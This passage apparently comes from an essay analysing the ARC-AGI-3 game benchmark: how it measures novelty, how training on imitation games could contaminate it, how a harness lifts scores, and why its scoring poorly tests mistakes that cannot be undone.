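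But a new game may still lie within a network's hypothesis class. The designers tested novelty by checking whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. This makes the games different from each other, but they all draw on the same basic ideas, such as lasting objects, simple geometry, gravity and bouncing, and their rules are deterministic. A system that can combine these ideas can express the rules of a game it has never seen, and a few dozen moves may be enough to identify them. The games may also be somewhat familiar. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that developers can train models on large numbers of imitation games, and says that something like this probably happened with the two earlier ARC-AGI benchmarks.

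The scores also show that the hypothesis class belongs to the whole system, not only to the weights. On a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness containing human-written strategies, so the weights were good enough once the system had the right strategy. On another game it scored 0.0% both ways, which could have any of the three causes.

The games are a poor test of mistakes that an agent can't undo. Some have an Undo action, and the benchmark is designed to count risk, lost progress and wasted time all as extra actions. An agent that presses an unknown button to see what happens usually loses a little efficiency and gains information, so the scoring favours quick experiments over caution. At worst, the agent fails that game completely. The set used to test these models has 55 equally weighted games, so failing one lowers the agent's score by at most 1.8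 percentage points and doesn't affect the next game. For the benchmark to resemble the choice between heaven and hell, a single wrong move in the first game would have to reduce the score on all 55 to zero.
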